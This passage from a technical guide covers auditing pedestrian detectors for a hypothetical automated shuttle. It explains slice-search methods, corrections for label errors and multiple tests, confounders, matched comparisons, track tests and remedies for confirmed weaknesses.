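In rain at night, the detector misses a third of the people in dark clothes, well above the shuttle's limit of 10%, and SliceLine doesn't report this slice. The slice is below the minimum size, but lowering the minimum wouldn't help, because its score is also negative. Sagadeeva and Boehm also found on their own data that even a very low minimum barely changed the best scores, because the size term already lowered the scores of small slices.

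The next table shows how high the miss rate has to be before a slice of the shuttle's data scores above zero.

| Samples in the slice | Miss rate at which the score reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 200 | 31.1% |
| 400 | 17.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% |

A slice with fewer than 1,000 samples can therefore break the 10% limit and still not appear on the list. A slice that meets the minimum size needs at least 63 misses to appear, and the slice with dark clothing has only 51.

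The size term suits a developer who wants to raise a model's average score, since fixing a large slice raises it more, but it suits a safety audit much less well. A condition may be rare in the test set because it is rare on the route or because the team happened to record on dry evenings, and the size term penalises it equally in either case. The slice score also doesn't account for how badly somebody might be hurt. SliceLine accepts any non-negative number as a sample's error, so the engineers could weight a miss five metres ahead of the shuttle more heavily than one at 25 metres. That would help with severity, but the penalty on small slices would stay the same.

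The shuttle's engineers therefore use SliceLine's ranking only to decide which weaknesses to investigate first. For the safety case, they report all 767 slices, flag every one with a miss rate above 10%, and list separately those with too few samples to judge. Small slices shouldn't be dropped, because a sample too small to show that a condition is safe can still show that it is dangerous. For example, the detector missed 51 of the 150 people in dark clothes, compared with the 15 or so expected at a 10% miss rate.

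#### How many attributes to combine

Like the score, the software's settings can hide a weakness. By default, the open-source Python library sliceline ignores combinations with fewer than ten samples and combines at most four attributes, so it does not examine the shuttle's full combinations of five. Gannamaneni and colleagues searched only up to pairs in their experiments, and that setting would miss the combination of rain, night and dark clothing. An assessor needs to see the weight, the minimum size, the maximum number of attributes and the length of the list alongside the results.

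There is good evidence that a search limited to pairs of conditions can miss more severe failures. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2024) used a tagging model to attach words such as "black" or "branch" to photographs, then measured an image classifier's accuracy for each combination of tags. The classifier recognised 86% of apes overall. On photographs not used in the search, its accuracy was between 69% and 73% for apes with one of the tags "hang", "branch" and "black", about 55% for each pair, and 41% for all three.

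The same pattern held on average across four datasets. On one of them, Living17, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for images with all three of a group's tags, 17 for images with two of them and 8 for images with one. The researchers had selected groups in which every tag lowered accuracy, so some of this difference follows from the selection, but it persisted on new photographs. The misclassified orange minivans in the PromptAttack experiment were also defined by a combination of several attributes.

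Deeper searches produce more false alarms. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced Slice Finder, warns that some slices will look bad by chance when a search examines many. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider this unlikely to matter when the minimum slice size is large and people inspect the results. An auditor who lowers the minimum to catch rare conditions loses much of that protection, so the slices found are only possible failures until the team confirms them.

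### Searching with imperfect labels

SliceLine treats the labels in its table as correct, but image labels are often wrong. The Fraunhofer method, which Gannamaneni and colleagues call the Systematic Weakness Detector, therefore runs SliceLine twice, first with the observed error rates and then with rates corrected for label errors. It then merges the two lists of slices, sorts them by score, and removes duplicates and slices whose labels carry too little information. On the shuttle, the correction raises the miss rate in moderate rain from 14% to 18.6% and the estimated size of the slice from 2,000 to 2,300, which raises the slice's score from 1.26 to 2.20.

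The researchers first tried the method on artificial data in which they had planted every weakness, so they knew what it should find. They generated 200,000 rows with nine yes-or-no dimensions. In four of these dimensions, one value applied to only about 5% of rows. They added wrong labels at three levels and repeated the experiment 100 times at each. The nine dimensions give 162 single attributes and pairs of attributes, about 30 of which counted as weak.

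| Label quality | Approximate label precision | Search with observed rates | Merged search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Above 80% | Finds practically all weak slices | Finds practically all weak slices |
| Medium | 40% to 70% | Misses many | Finds many more, with some false alarms |
| Bad | 10% to 40% for the attribute itself | Finds only the few most obvious | Finds most, with more false alarms |

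Most of the gain came from the correction, and merging added little to it. With medium and bad labels, the observed rates greatly understated the difference between weak and ordinary slices, while the corrected rates were either close to the true rates or too high.

This experiment favours the correction because the researchers generated the wrong labels independently of the model's errors, as the correction assumes. A real labeller and a real detector may fail on the same images, so the result shows that the correction works when the errors are independent, but it is much weaker evidence of how the correction would perform in real conditions, such as on a wet street.

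### A check against human labels

The human labels in CelebA allow a harder test. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran SliceLine on these labels to produce a reference ranking, which they call the oracle, and compared their method with it. The model under test, a widely used image classifier, recognised a person in 94.4% of the 202,599 photographs. When it failed, its most common outputs included "artifact" and "pompadour", probably because it classified a hat or hairstyle instead of the person.

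The method's seven highest-ranked slices included the six worst in the reference ranking. Women in hats, the worst of these, came third, with a corrected error rate of 61%, compared with a true rate of 69%. People in hats without beards came first because the correction raised their rate to 69%, well above the true 51%. The search therefore found the worst slices, but its order and error rates weren't reliable enough to quote in a safety case. Extended to 60 slices, the list contained every weak slice in the reference ranking, along with some that weren't weak.

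All seven slices involve a hat, combined with attributes such as "not bald", "no eyeglasses" or "not smiling". Some of these attributes barely narrow the slice. By the human labels, 9,795 people wore a hat and were not bald, which is nearly everyone who wore a hat. Seven listed weaknesses can therefore be a single weakness, and a developer who counted entries would overestimate how much the search had found.

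Rezaei and colleagues avoid such padding by requiring every attribute in a combination to matter. Their method rejects a pair if removing either attribute raises the model's accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The threshold is 5 points for a triple and 2.5 for a group of four. On the shuttle, dark clothing raises the miss rate in rain at night from 25% to 34%, so the clothing attribute passes. To show that all three attributes belong in the description, the engineers would still have to compare the triple's miss rate with the rates for dark clothing at night in any weather and for dark clothing in moderate rain at any hour.

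### Results on driving and rail models

Gannamaneni and colleagues then applied the method to three models that find pedestrians. One is an object detector, and the other two are segmentation models, which assign a class to each pixel of an image. The railway model came from an industrial partner, and the researchers had no details of how it was trained. The average error rates below are calculated from the gaps the researchers list between each slice and the average.

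| Images and model | Average error | Slice with the highest error among the top five | Samples | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, Faster R-CNN | 5.7% | Occluded, not blurry | 319 | 22.1% |
| Cityscapes, SETR | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% |
| RailSem19, Panoptic-FCN | 64% | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% |

The corrected errors are between 1.6 and 7 times the average. If they are accurate, all three models have serious weaknesses. The Cityscapes result would also be a serious finding about fairness, because all five top slices involve dark skin, including women with dark skin at 9.0% and everyone with dark skin at 5.9%.

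However, these images have no human labels to compare with, and some of the figures look doubtful. On BDD100k, all five top slices include the attribute "not blurry", which would mean the detector does worse on sharp images of people than on blurred ones. In the researchers' own checks, only 48% of the pedestrians that CLIP labelled "not blurry" were sharp, and 71% of those labelled "blurry" were blurred. The denominator in the correction formula is then only 0.19, so a change of one percentage point in the observed error of the "not blurry" group moves its corrected error by almost four points. With 60 checks, the uncertainty in the 48% alone could put the denominator between about 0.06 and 0.32.

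The corrected rates also contradict each other. The list contains 773 pedestrians who were "not blurry", with an error rate of 12.6%, or about 98 misses. It gives a rate of 21.0% for the 508 of them in dark clothes, or about 107 misses. A group can't contain fewer misses than one of its subgroups, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The same happens on Cityscapes, where dark-skinned adults account for about 72 misses and all people with dark skin for only 59. An auditor can run this check on any list of corrected slices without labelling more images. These contradictions also make SliceLine's pruning unsafe on corrected rates, because pruning assumes that no slice has more misses than a broader slice containing it. Gannamaneni and colleagues didn't use pruning, though their reason was that their list of dimensions was short.

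In the railway results, the reported error rate for young people with dark skin is 1.0, and the reported gap between this slice and the average is 0.46. Since the average is about 0.64, the formula appears to have produced an impossible rate of 1.10, which was then capped at 1. CLIP's poor labels for age and skin colour on RailSem19 explain how this could happen, because the denominators for the two dimensions are 0.39 and 0.45, and their product is about 0.18.

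None of this shows that the models treat these groups equally. CLIP may have labelled people standing in shadow as dark-skinned, in which case the slice partly measures shadow, or the models may miss people with dark skin more often. A few hundred careful human labels would settle much of the question, and the search has shown where those labels are needed. Whatever they show, a railway model that fails on nearly two thirds of the pedestrians in the test needs better overall performance first.

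### Searching without a list of dimensions

All the methods so far depend on a list of dimensions. Open-ended methods group the images first and look for a description afterwards. They start from embeddings, such as CLIP's, in which similar images tend to lie close together.

DOMINO (Stanford, 2022) groups images that look alike and on which the tested model makes similar mistakes. It fits a mixture model to CLIP embeddings and the tested model's errors to form the groups, then generates a phrase to describe each one. SVM-FD (Saachi Jain and colleagues, 2023) finds the direction in CLIP's embeddings that best separates failures from successes and describes that direction in words. Spotlight (Greg d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) clusters embeddings from the tested model's final layers, and people then have to work out what the images in each cluster have in common.

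Gannamaneni and colleagues ran all three methods on the CelebA classifier and compared each method's top slice with the five worst slices in the reference ranking. They measured the overlap between two slices as the number of photographs in both divided by the number in at least one. For example, two slices of 6,000 photographs each that share 2,000 have an overlap of 0.2.

| Method | Photographs in top slice | Error in top slice | Overlap with each of the five reference slices | Share of all the model's misses |
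|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13 to 0.24 | 64% |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31 to 0.32 | 33% |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11 to 0.16 | 24% |

The last figure for SVM-FD is hard to reconcile with the others, because the slice's size and error rate imply that it contains only about 10% of the misses.

DOMINO's top slice holds 64% of all the misses. A model rarely makes most of its errors for a single reason, so the slice is probably close to a plain collection of failures, too broad to describe usefully. DOMINO's descriptions of it include "a photo of the vocalist person" and "a band photo of a person", which would hardly help a developer decide which images to collect. Spotlight's slice has an error rate of 92%, but the method gives no description, and the researchers couldn't tell from samples what set the photographs apart.

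The comparison is somewhat unfair to these methods, because the reference ranking contains only slices built from the nine dimensions the researchers chose. An open-ended method that found a real weakness outside those dimensions would show a low overlap. DOMINO's fifth slice may be such a case. It contains 2,307 photographs, many of tennis players and other athletes, and has an error rate of 18% against an average of 5.6%. None of the nine dimensions covers sport, so SliceLine couldn't have described this group. SVM-FD described its only slice as "a photo of a person wearing a hat". That is a fair summary of the seven slices the Fraunhofer method reported, but it omits that the model does worst on women in hats.

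The embeddings themselves may cause the difficulty with descriptions. Rezaei and colleagues measured distances between CelebA photographs in CLIP's embeddings and found that two photographs with at least five attributes in common had a 34% chance of being further apart than two picked at random. A cluster can therefore leave out many images that belong to a weakness and include others that don't, and no phrase will describe such a mixture well.

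### Generating the attributes automatically

Other methods keep readable attributes but have a model propose them. HiBug (2023) uses a GPT-based model to assign attributes to a dataset. Its successor, HiBug2 (2025), first released as DebugAgent, adds a search through combinations of attributes with a minimum sample count and a maximum depth, much as SliceLine does. AdaVision, by Irena Gao and colleagues, instead relies on a person to test the model in repeated rounds and check that each group makes sense. This takes human time but avoids groups that nobody can name.

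A fixed vocabulary of attributes describes relations between objects poorly. The shuttle's occlusion dimension records how much of a person is hidden but not what hides them. A pedestrian behind another pedestrian may be a special case, because the detector could discard the hidden pedestrian's box as a duplicate of the other's. The "partial occlusion" label groups these pedestrians with those behind parked vans.

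*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole phrases to deal with this problem. A language model suggests conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle at night", and more suggestions come from patterns in automatically written captions of the test images. A vision-language model then scores how well each phrase fits each object, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a phrase if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. If the detector has trouble with bicycles at night, it should fail more often on objects that clearly fit the phrase than on doubtful cases.

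The Apple researchers also built a benchmark for detectors. They ran four detectors on more than 12,000 public images. Three experts studied the errors and defined 21 kinds of failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these definitions, partly for a companion segmentation set. For each kind of failure, a method's main score is the share of its ten best-matching objects that belong to that kind.

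| Method | Share of the top ten that are correct |
|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.73 |
| HiBug2 | 0.63 |
| HiBug, adapted to single objects | 0.31 |
| FACTS, a clustering method adapted to detection | 0.28 |

GH-ESD did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false alarms (0.64). It also produced a much shorter list than HiBug2, with 102 slices against 3,666. A language model used as a judge rated 74% of the GH-ESD slices as relevant to a failure the experts had defined, compared with 36% for HiBug2. These differences would matter more to someone who has to investigate every entry than the 0.10 gain in the main score.

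The suggestions from general knowledge contributed most, scoring 0.62 on their own, compared with 0.21 for those drawn from the captions and 0.73 for the two together. This result supports hazard analysis, where experts also begin with what is known to make a person hard to see, but it is weak evidence that the same ranking would hold for a particular route.

The benchmark is easier than real auditing. Zhang and colleagues corrected every error in the detectors' output that belonged to none of the defined failures, so a method never had to separate a pattern from scattered mistakes. A method also couldn't get credit for finding a weakness that the experts had overlooked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic suggestions may be incomplete and that a search can't reveal failures that barely appear in the test data.

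More recent methods mostly require less data or less access to the model. *DEXTER* (2025) derives descriptive words from a classifier without using its training data. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities, which could help an outside auditor when a supplier won't allow inspection of the model. On Waterbirds, a test in which some birds appear against the wrong background, it reached 88.6% accuracy on the worst group after correcting for the bias it had found, close to the results of methods with full access. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups errors by the concepts that a model itself predicts. These results come from image classification, often on datasets with one or two known biases, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods would work for detecting pedestrians in a crowded street.

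### Combining the two kinds of search

Only a search along fixed dimensions can show where the model does well. If the shuttle's table shows a 4% miss rate at dusk, based on thousands of pedestrians, that supports a claim about dusk. An open-ended search returns groups of failures, and finding no failures doesn't mean that none exist. DOMINO, for example, recovered only about a third of the weaknesses that its developers had planted. But an open-ended search can reveal a condition that engineers hadn't listed.

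The shuttle's engineers can use this method to look for gaps such as low sun, which none of the five dimensions records. They first set aside the misses in slices that SliceLine has already flagged, because otherwise the method would probably return rain at night again. They then run it on the remaining misses and the pedestrians the detector found. Suppose one group consists mostly of washed-out daytime images. An engineer looks through them and suspects low sun, so the team uses the logs to add the sun's position for all 20,000 pedestrians as a sixth dimension and runs SliceLine again.

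DOMINO and Spotlight use the model's errors to form groups, so a group with an error rate of 92% may come from a condition in which the model fails far less often. The team therefore has to label the detected pedestrians as well as the missed ones. Only the miss rate over all pedestrians in low sun can be compared with the 10% limit. The team should also measure this rate on new images, since including the misses that led the team to this dimension would overstate it.

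Some groups of images will be hard to describe. If two engineers name different causes for the same group, they can test both as dimensions. If neither can name a cause, they should keep the images and record the group as unexplained. An unexplained group can't support a statement about an operating condition, but a new dimension or an accident report might later help explain it.

Suggestions from a language model fit into the same routine, and they can be useful even when the search can't test them. In the GH-ESD experiments, "cars occluded severely by trees" was a plausible suggestion but had too few examples to support a conclusion. An audit team can't report a new weakness from such a result, but it can look for that scene on its next recording drive.

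## Checking that a weakness is real and finding its cause

The search of the hypothetical shuttle's test set found several suspect slices, including moderate rain on lit streets at night, where the detector missed 100 of 400 pedestrians. Before the engineers spend money on a remedy, they need to know whether new recordings would show the same weakness and whether rain and darkness cause it. A slice can have a high miss rate by chance, especially if its samples come from only a few drives, or because it contains more of something else that makes detection harder, such as half-hidden people.

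### False alarms from testing many slices

A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least as many misses as were observed if the slice's true miss rate were no higher than average. Engineers who test at the 5% level flag a slice when its p-value is below 5%. The shuttle's 14 single attributes and 78 pairs make 92 slices, so a detector with the same miss rate in every condition would still produce about 92 × 0.05 = 4.6 false alarms. A search of all 767 slices would produce about 38.

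Because the slices overlap, false alarms tend to come in groups. If the detector happens to miss a few extra people in light rain at junctions, the engineers may flag "light rain", "junction" and the combination of the two. All three flags come from the same few misses, so they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence of a weakness.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%, however much the slices overlap. The table shows the effect on a slice of 200 independent samples when the average miss rate is 5%.

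| Slices tested | p-value needed | Misses needed | Chance of flagging a slice whose true miss rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 86% |
| 92 | 0.054% | 22 | 35% |
| 767 | 0.0065% | 25 | 14% |

The drawback of the correction for a safety audit is that it discards real weaknesses along with the false ones. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a milder method, which keeps the share of flags that are false to no more than about 5% on average, provided that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. The engineers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 5%/92, the next with twice that, and so on. They find the last p-value that is below its threshold, then flag its slice and every slice before it.

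Investigating a false alarm takes the team some extra recording, but wrongly dismissing a weakness may lead to a pedestrian's death. The shuttle's engineers therefore use the uncorrected 5% significance level to decide what to investigate, and apply a correction before stating that a weakness is real. Rain at night is significant with or without the correction, because the model missed 100 of 400 pedestrians and the average miss rate would give about 20.

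A team can claim that all 92 slices have miss rates below the 10% limit without correcting for multiple tests. If it makes the claim only when every slice passes its own test at the 5% level, the chance of making it wrongly is at most 5%. But if the team publishes a list of the slices that passed, the list can include bad slices that passed by chance. Of 20 slices with true miss rates exactly at the limit, about one would pass.

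### Confirmation on new data

Suppose the search also flagged dusk in shared spaces, where the detector missed 18 of 200 pedestrians, or 9%. The p-value is about 1.2%, which would be good evidence from a single test, but chance alone would produce about one such slice among 92. The engineers record another 200 pedestrians in shared spaces at dusk, and the detector misses 9 of them, or 4.5%, so the first result was probably mostly bad luck.

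A search selects slices for their high miss rates, some of which are high partly by chance, so the rates it reports are too high on average. The safety case should therefore quote the miss rate from the new data. Confirmation also requires fewer tests than the search, so each test can use a less strict threshold. If the engineers test only five candidates, the Bonferroni level is 1% for each, and a slice of 200 needs 19 misses to be confirmed instead of 22. This raises the chance of confirming a slice with a true miss rate of 10% from 35% to 63%.

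A team that can't wait for new recordings can set aside part of its existing data before the search. It should divide the data by whole drives, because otherwise neighbouring video frames of the same person could end up in both parts. The slice definitions, the confidence cut-off and the detector version must stay fixed until confirmation is complete. If the engineers then use the reserved data to choose between two remedies, they need other data to confirm that the chosen one works.

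### Pedestrians from the same drive

A 95% confidence interval is a range for the true miss rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time. For 100 misses among 400 independent samples, Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, gives an interval of 21.0% to 29.5%.

The 400 pedestrians are not independent, however. Suppose they come from 25 drives, with 16 on each. Everyone recorded on one drive shares the same shower, the same street lamps and the same drops on the lens, so the detector does well on some drives and badly on others. Statisticians measure this similarity as a correlation, usually written ρ, which is 0 if pedestrians from the same drive are no more alike than any others and 1 if the detector always finds or misses all of them together. With n samples in total and m on each drive:

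effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 400 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 100. The 400 pedestrians provide about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval widens to 17.5%–34.3%. The lower end is still well above the shuttle's 10% limit, so the weakness remains.

A finding from a larger slice can be less certain. The detector missed 280 of the 2,000 pedestrians labelled "moderate rain", or 14%, with an interval of 12.5% to 15.6% if the 2,000 were independent samples. If they came from 40 drives with 50 pedestrians each, they would carry about as much information as 185 independent samples, and the interval would widen to 9.7% to 19.7%, which includes the limit. Correcting for wrong rain labels raises the range to roughly 12% to 27%, before allowing for uncertainty in the label checks.

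The engineers can estimate the correlation from how much the miss rate varies between drives. With 16 pedestrians per drive and a true miss rate of 25%, chance alone would give the drives' miss rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A correlation of 0.2 would double that to about 22. Alternatively, they can use a cluster bootstrap, in which software draws 25 drives at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and calculates their miss rate. The software repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The bootstrap needs no formula for the correlation, but it is unreliable with few drives.

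More pedestrians from the same drives add little to the effective sample size. Doubling the number from 16 to 32 on each of the 25 drives raises it from 100 to 111, and no number of pedestrians from these drives could raise it above 125. Another 25 drives with 16 pedestrians each would raise it to 200.

Ignoring the correlation also produces many more false alarms. If each slice's effective sample size is a quarter of its actual size, the true standard error is twice the one the test uses, and a test meant to flag 5% of ordinary slices flags about 20%. The 92 slices would then give about 19 false alarms instead of 4.6.

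### Conditions that occur together

Auditors may attribute a weakness to the wrong condition even when it reappears in every new recording. Suppose residents park along the shuttle's route in the evening, so the night images contain more people partly hidden by cars. Occlusion is then a confounder, a factor associated with both the named condition (night) and the missed detections.

| Condition | Missed, not hidden | Missed, partly or heavily hidden | Missed, all |
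|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 96 of 4,800 (2%) | 144 of 1,200 (12%) | 240 of 6,000 (4%) |
| Lit night, dry | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 140 of 2,000 (7%) |
| Lit night, moderate rain | 38 of 200 (19%) | 62 of 200 (31%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

On dry nights, the detector misses 7% of pedestrians, nearly twice the daytime rate. But the day and night rates are the same for pedestrians who are equally hidden. The whole difference comes from parked cars hiding more people at night, so collecting more night images of people in plain view would not help. In rain at night, the detector misses 19% of pedestrians who are not hidden, so occlusion can't explain that weakness.

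The 7% is still correct for dry nights on this route, and the people behind the parked cars are still in danger. But the remedy changes, and so does how well the figure would apply to another town, where the parking might be different.

### Matched comparisons

Splitting a table by five factors at once leaves most cells nearly empty. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) instead pair up similar pedestrians. They call the comparison counterfactual because it estimates how the model would have performed if only one attribute had been different.

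They used the driving simulator CARLA to produce 7,394 images of one virtual town and trained a segmentation model on them. The simulator builds its pedestrians from a stock of digital figures, and the model did worse on some figures than on others. To find out whether the figure itself was responsible, the researchers compared two figures at a time:

1. They took each pedestrian in the smaller group and searched the other group for the most similar one. Similarity depended on distance from the vehicle, the share of the body in view, the number of pixels, the size of the bounding box and the horizontal position in the image.
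2. They scaled each property to run from 0 to 1 and discarded pairs that were more than 0.2 apart.
3. They averaged the difference in the model's score, here the IoU for each pedestrian, over the remaining pairs.

They compared the two figures with the lowest scores, numbers 9 and 23, with the four that had the highest.

| Figure | Gap in IoU before matching | Gap in IoU after matching |
|---|---|---|
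| 9 | 0.16 to 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| 23 | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

For figure 9 the gap almost disappeared, so the figure was probably not the cause. It had appeared more often in difficult situations. Results for the four strong figures also support this. For three of them, the pedestrians that matched figure 9 scored only about 0.38 to 0.43, while the unmatched ones scored 0.60 to 0.62. For figure 23 the gap grew slightly. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that more training images of figure 23 could help, while more of figure 9 would be ineffective.

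The evidence is narrower than a safety audit needs. The analysis covers 24,424 pedestrians whom the model at least partly detected, so it excludes those the model missed completely, who matter most. The researchers measured performance on the training images and gave no confidence intervals. Matching can also balance only recorded attributes, and each figure combines clothing, skin colour and body shape, so the result for figure 23 does not show which of these causes the weakness.

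The shuttle's engineers can use the same idea with recorded images. They pair each of the 400 pedestrians in rain at night with one on a dry night at a similar distance, on the same type of road, and with the same clothing and degree of occlusion. Suppose the detector misses only the pedestrian in rain in 85 pairs, only the one on the dry night in 13, and both in 15. If rain made no difference, the 98 pairs with one miss would divide about evenly. The observed split is very unlikely to be chance, even after allowing for repeated drives. The estimated effect of rain is 72 extra misses per 400 people, or 18 percentage points. The engineers should also report how many pedestrians had no close match, because the result does not apply to them.

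Matching on too much can hide a real cause. Rain probably leads to misses partly by putting drops on the lens. If the engineers compared only images with equally wet lenses, they would remove that part of rain's effect and might conclude that rain is harmless. Similarly, the model may miss children partly because they appear small in the image. A developer can compare children with adults who appear equally small to find out whether anything besides size is responsible, but the operator can't use that comparison to estimate how often the shuttle will miss a child.

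### Physical tests

On a test track, engineers can change one condition and keep the rest fixed, which also balances unrecorded factors. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, did this with a 2023 Honda CR-V, a 2023 Mazda CX-5 and a 2023 Subaru Forester. The tests concern automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function, so they are not direct evidence about an automated shuttle.

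Pedestrian crash prevention systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% in general, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's release *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Kidd and Spivey cite earlier research that found a reduction by day but not at night, and they tested whether better lighting or clothing would help. An adult-sized mannequin crossed the road as each car approached at 40 km/h. It wore white, black, black with reflective strips, or black trousers with a highly reflective jacket (Autobody News, *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*). The crossing was either unlit or lit to 10 lux or the recommended 20 lux.

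*High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025) reports that the Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%. Neither car slowed when the mannequin wore reflective strips. Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025) adds that the Honda hit the mannequin in every run with the reflective jacket. The Subaru hit the mannequin once, with reflective strips at 10 lux, after slowing by more than 80%.

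Two of the cars hit the mannequin so often that collision counts could barely show whether clothing made things worse. The complete absence of braking is more informative. The strips follow the moving limbs, which helps human drivers recognise a person, but Kidd suggests in Safety + Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says* that the strips "probably confounded" the cars' sensors. This is still a guess, because the test measured the whole car's behaviour and could not distinguish a missed detection from a decision not to brake.

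The finding gives the shuttle's engineers a reason to add reflective clothing to their list of dimensions and to look for road workers in their images. Their annotators would label a black suit with reflective strips "dark", so the "bright" and "dark" categories would never reveal a problem with the strips. A hazard analysis could easily have treated reflective clothing as safe.

To examine rain at night, the engineers could drive the shuttle past a mannequin in eight set-ups, with a sprinkler on or off, by day or under street lamps, and with the mannequin in a dark or a bright coat. Changing only the rain, always by day, would miss a weakness that appears only when rain and darkness combine. Fifty passes of the same mannequin, like fifty pedestrians from one drive, don't give fifty independent results, so the engineers need several mannequins, positions and evenings, and should mix the order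 of the set-ups. The test helps to establish a cause but doesn't supply the miss rate for the street, because sprinklers may not reproduce real rain and a mannequin is not a person.

### A fairness study that changed its conclusion

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), a study of pedestrian detectors by Li, Chen and colleagues, raised all of these problems. The researchers ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four public datasets and compared miss rates by gender, age and skin tone. They later revised the paper and presented it at a software engineering conference in June 2025.

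| Question | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | Detectors missed people with dark skin more often, by 7.52 percentage points | No clear gap: 29.71% missed with dark skin, 30.15% with light skin |
| Age | Detectors missed children more often, by 19.67 points | The same conclusion, with a gap of 20.14 points |
| Lighting | Poor light widened the gap for dark skin | Poor light widened the gap for children, and detectors missed women more often at night |

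The first version's result on skin tone came almost entirely from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX with a gap of 30.71 points and RetinaNet with 28.03. The other six had an average gap of about 0.2 points. In the later versions, the gaps for YOLOX and RetinaNet were small and in the opposite direction, while the average for the other six barely changed, at about 0.3 points. New skin-tone labels would probably have changed the results for all eight, so a change in the trained models, settings or scoring of those two is more likely, though the figures alone can't show which.

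King's College London's press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* publicised the original finding, including the claim that poor light widened the gap. An auditor who relied on it would plan a remedy for a gap that the researchers no longer report. The revision doesn't prove that detectors treat skin tones equally. At night, the detector CSP missed 92.21% of people with light skin and 92.44% of those with dark skin, and miss rates that high leave little room for a difference between the groups.

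The conclusion on age is much better supported. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Its cause is less certain. Li and colleagues observe that children have smaller bounding boxes than adults and that missed pedestrians also have smaller boxes, which suggests that size is responsible. They also repeated the comparison with only 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, and the gap remained. But removing adults at random doesn't change their expected miss rate, so this check was almost certain to succeed and doesn't test whether size is the cause. Comparing children with adults of the same height in the image would be more informative.

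In the later versions, the average miss rate for adults was roughly twice as high at night (37.72%) as by day (18.80%). The increase varied widely between detectors. Faster R-CNN's miss rate rose only from 4.50% to 7.34%, while ALFNet's rose from 26.52% to 65.10%. The gap between women and men grew from 0.09 percentage points by day to 3.37 at night, and all eight detectors missed women more often at night. However, two of the four datasets contain only daytime images and a third contains only night-time ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of lighting with other differences between datasets. In the fourth, which has both, the difference between men and women was less pronounced.

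Some of the significant differences may also be due to chance. The journal version contains 192 comparisons across overall performance, lighting, contrast and weather, and Li and colleagues call a difference significant when its p-value is below 5%. If no real differences existed, about ten comparisons would still meet that threshold by chance. Their test also treats pedestrians as independent, although many appear together in an image. The eight detectors were all tested on the same people, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among eight separate studies would be.

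The results for rain show the opposite mistake. The journal version suggests that rain may reduce bias, partly because three detectors no longer had a significant age gap. But every miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which points to a sample of about 20 children. One of the three detectors still had a gap of 12 points, but with so few children the standard error is about that large. The average gap across all eight detectors hardly changed, from 21.28 points in dry weather to 21.57 in rain.

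## Responding to a confirmed weakness

The hypothetical shuttle's engineers have confirmed that the detector misses about 25% of pedestrians in moderate rain on lit streets at night. The limit is 10%. They can respond in five ways, which they can combine.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data and retrain | The training set has few images of the condition | Takes months and may raise the miss rate elsewhere |
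| Add a sensor or rely more on an existing one | The camera image contains too little information | The other sensor may be weak in the same condition |
| Slow down | The detector finds people late | Does little for people it never finds |
| Remove the condition from the ODD | The condition is rare and the vehicle can recognise it | The service stops whenever the condition occurs |
| Accept the risk | The condition adds little to the total risk | Relies on estimates that may be wrong |

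The choice of fix depends on the cause of the weakness. If drops on the lens cause most of the misses, a small wiper may help more than 10,000 new training images.

### Retraining on the weak condition

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on extra images. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a large image classifier on 600 images from 30 groups where it often failed, such as lemons next to tea. Accuracy on new images from these groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. However, fine-tuning on 600 ordinary images of the same kinds of object raised accuracy on those new images to 82.5%, so more than half of the gain was possible without knowing the model's weaknesses.

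Untargeted data can make a detector worse on a weak class. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) measures detection by mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that reflects both misses and false alarms across classes. Adding a synthetic version of the whole training set raised mAP by 2.08 points but lowered the score for bicycles, one of the three rarest classes. Generating scenes and objects that matched the detector's current weaknesses improved the scores for all three rare classes.

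A team can also make more use of images it already has. Zhang and colleagues searched a public training set for bicycles partly hidden by a person and gave the failure-prone examples more weight in training, which improved the detector's results for bicycles in general. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts chose eight weak slices, and the model trained for one more pass on similar images. Matching images to a written description of the slice was the best way to pick them, but it gave the largest gain in recall on only five of the eight slices. The shuttle's engineers should therefore measure the effect on each slice they tried to repair.

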